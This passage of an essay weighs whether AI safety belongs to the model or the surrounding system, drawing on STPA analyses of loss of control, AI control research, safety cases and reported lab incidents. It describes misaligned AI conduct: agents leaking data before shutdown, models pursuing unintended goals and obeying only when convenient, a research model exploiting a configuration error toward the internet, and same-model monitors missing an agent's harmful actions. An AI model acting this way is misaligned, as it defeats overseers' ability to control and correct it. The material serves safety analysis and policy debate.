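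One command in the analysis is the order to shut the agent down. Staff might not give it when data is leaking, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. To explain how the order could come too late, Mylius describes staff who notice the problem but wait because managers want the research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist. In a company where security staff have that authority, the agent may behave in exactly the same way, but the data stays inside.

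He also found a human cause and a technical one: the auditor was easier to persuade than the designers had assumed, and the reset did not fully work. Nothing in the design confirmed that the reset had taken effect, just as the indicator at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had power.

Mylius acknowledges that his analysis covers only one threat and only the period after deployment, and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis is qualitative, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The sketch he started from was not meant to be exhaustive, so adding causes to it is weak evidence of how STPA compares with other methods.

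Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, asked more generally how people could lose control of AI. They analysed a single control loop in which people, such as a provider's employees, oversee a process that contains an AI. They went through the loop part by part and compiled a table of possible causes. The people in charge may be too slow, or may depend on the AI so much that they are unwilling to switch it off. They may overestimate or underestimate what it can do. The AI may also have goals that nobody intended and obey commands only when they do not conflict with those goals.

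They tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They report that it was straightforward to use and that many of its rows applied, but this was an easy test because they wrote both the table and the example. They did not compare their approach with any other, and they left out systems with several interacting agents, AI that modifies itself, and everything that happens before operation. They also say that their framework does not try to address alignment, although several rows describe a misaligned model. An analyst can therefore record "the AI pursues a different goal" in the table as a possible hazard, but needs another method to find out whether it does.

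Mylius's scenario comes from research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. If this succeeds, a particular system can be safe without an aligned model, contrary to what Kroll and colleagues suggest. Similarly, the crossing program that waited only 25 seconds failed its test but still protected drivers. However, the safeguards around a misaligned agent would have to withstand everything it might try.

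### The case for studying the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Several facts about current models support his argument.

A huge number of systems use the same model. Suppose it wrongly deletes a customer's files in one task out of a million, and customers give it 100 million tasks a day (both figures are invented). It would then cause 100 accidents a day, but a customer with 1,000 tasks a day would see one about every three years and would probably put it down to bad luck. Only the developer could notice the pattern, and one round of retraining could reduce the number of accidents for every customer. Leveson asks of any hazard who can see all the parts involved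 and has the power to restrict them. Here, the answer is the model's developer. The law partly reflects this, since the relevant Californian and European rules both define their scope in terms of models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Copies of a model can also miss the same problems. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful action goes undetected once in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses half of the agent's harmful actions, this happens once in 2,000 tasks. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without studying the model, and the safety of every system that uses this arrangement depends on the answer.

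An agent that works for hours can also undermine the domain assumptions around it. At the crossing, the gate falls within 10 seconds of the order however the program reasons. The assumption that a test computer has no route to the internet is less secure, because it can depend on whether the program inside looks for a configuration error and uses it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after its monitors caught a research model doing this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

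In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposed policies "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities" of building powerful AI. A rule that covers only the product on sale would miss anything that goes wrong during training, before the model has customers.

### What the two sides disagree about

Someone who takes the system-level view can reply that training also happens in a system, with a network, monitors, staff and managers, and that OpenAI's configuration error was a fault in that system. They can also reply that a model's dispositions are hard to separate from its surroundings. A test measures how the model behaves with certain instructions, certain tools and tasks of a certain length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that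 existing evaluations had missed, and that the company then changed both the model's training and the monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The claim "this model does not damage files" therefore needs stated conditions, like the speed limit in "this program is safe for a crossing where trains stay below 37.5 m/s".

These replies show that studying the model alone is not enough, which O'Keefe accepts, but they do not show that studying the model is optional. Developers who rely on prompts and answers repeat the mistake Leveson saw in software engineers. A safety analyst who treats the AI as a box and leaves its contents to others repeats the system engineers' mistake. That analyst needs someone who knows the model, just as the HAZOP team for Kletz's reactor needed someone who knew the fault rule.

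Kroll and colleagues say they do not dismiss technical work on models, so the two sides are fairly close on method but further apart on responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted because it is convenient. Under that belief, a developer could certify a model as safe and be liable only if that guarantee failed. If harm depends on context, lawmakers have to divide liability among developers, customers and the people who misuse the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

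The widest disagreement is over whether a model could be dangerous in almost any setting. Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and object to giving attention to hypothetical future inventions. Their historical cases cannot settle this, because they involve parts such as O-rings and control rods, which cannot look for gaps in the precautions around them as an AI might. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can also look for such gaps, and that STPA already deals with organisations where people may deceive their managers. But they add that an AI's speed and the scale of its deception may be different in kind, and they leave open whether their framework would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if an analysis found no workable way to control such a system, that would be a reason not to build it.

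The system-level argument is stronger for misuse by outsiders, because the missing information is outside the model. For long-running agents, the model itself matters more, because its tendencies affect whether the safeguards around it work.

### What the laboratories' documents argue about

Researchers who want AI developers to write safety cases have kept the condition that the argument must cover a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the phrase "in a given operational context", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes almost the same condition. A file of benchmark scores would therefore not qualify as a safety case.

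In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, so they concern the conditions of training as well as the model.

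OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers both. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. Before employees use a model more widely, it tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it adds protections against misuse. EconoTimes reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a review together before each new stage.

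OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output of its frontier research models stops automatically if the halting system becomes unavailable. This automatic stop follows the same logic as the reactor program that started with every measurement tripped. The ability to halt within 35 seconds would not help the company in Mylius's analysis, because its staff put off giving the order.

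Even ratings of a model tend to refer to the system around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating applies to the model and leads to stronger safeguards around it.

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain how capabilities, threats and protective measures fit together. In its 2025 pilot report, the company concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous action was "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the safeguards in place. The sabotage argument in the *Risk Report* (February 2026) opens with claims about the model, including what its training rewarded and what alignment tests found. In a talk about the pilot,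 *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company avoided the term "safety case" because in other fields it implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a fault that no test of a model's answers would have found. The company uses classifiers, separate programs that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers could have scored perfectly on every benchmark throughout that period, because the fault was that nobody had connected them to the platforms. Without them, Anthropic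 would have depended more heavily on the model's own refusals to stop users who asked for dangerous help.
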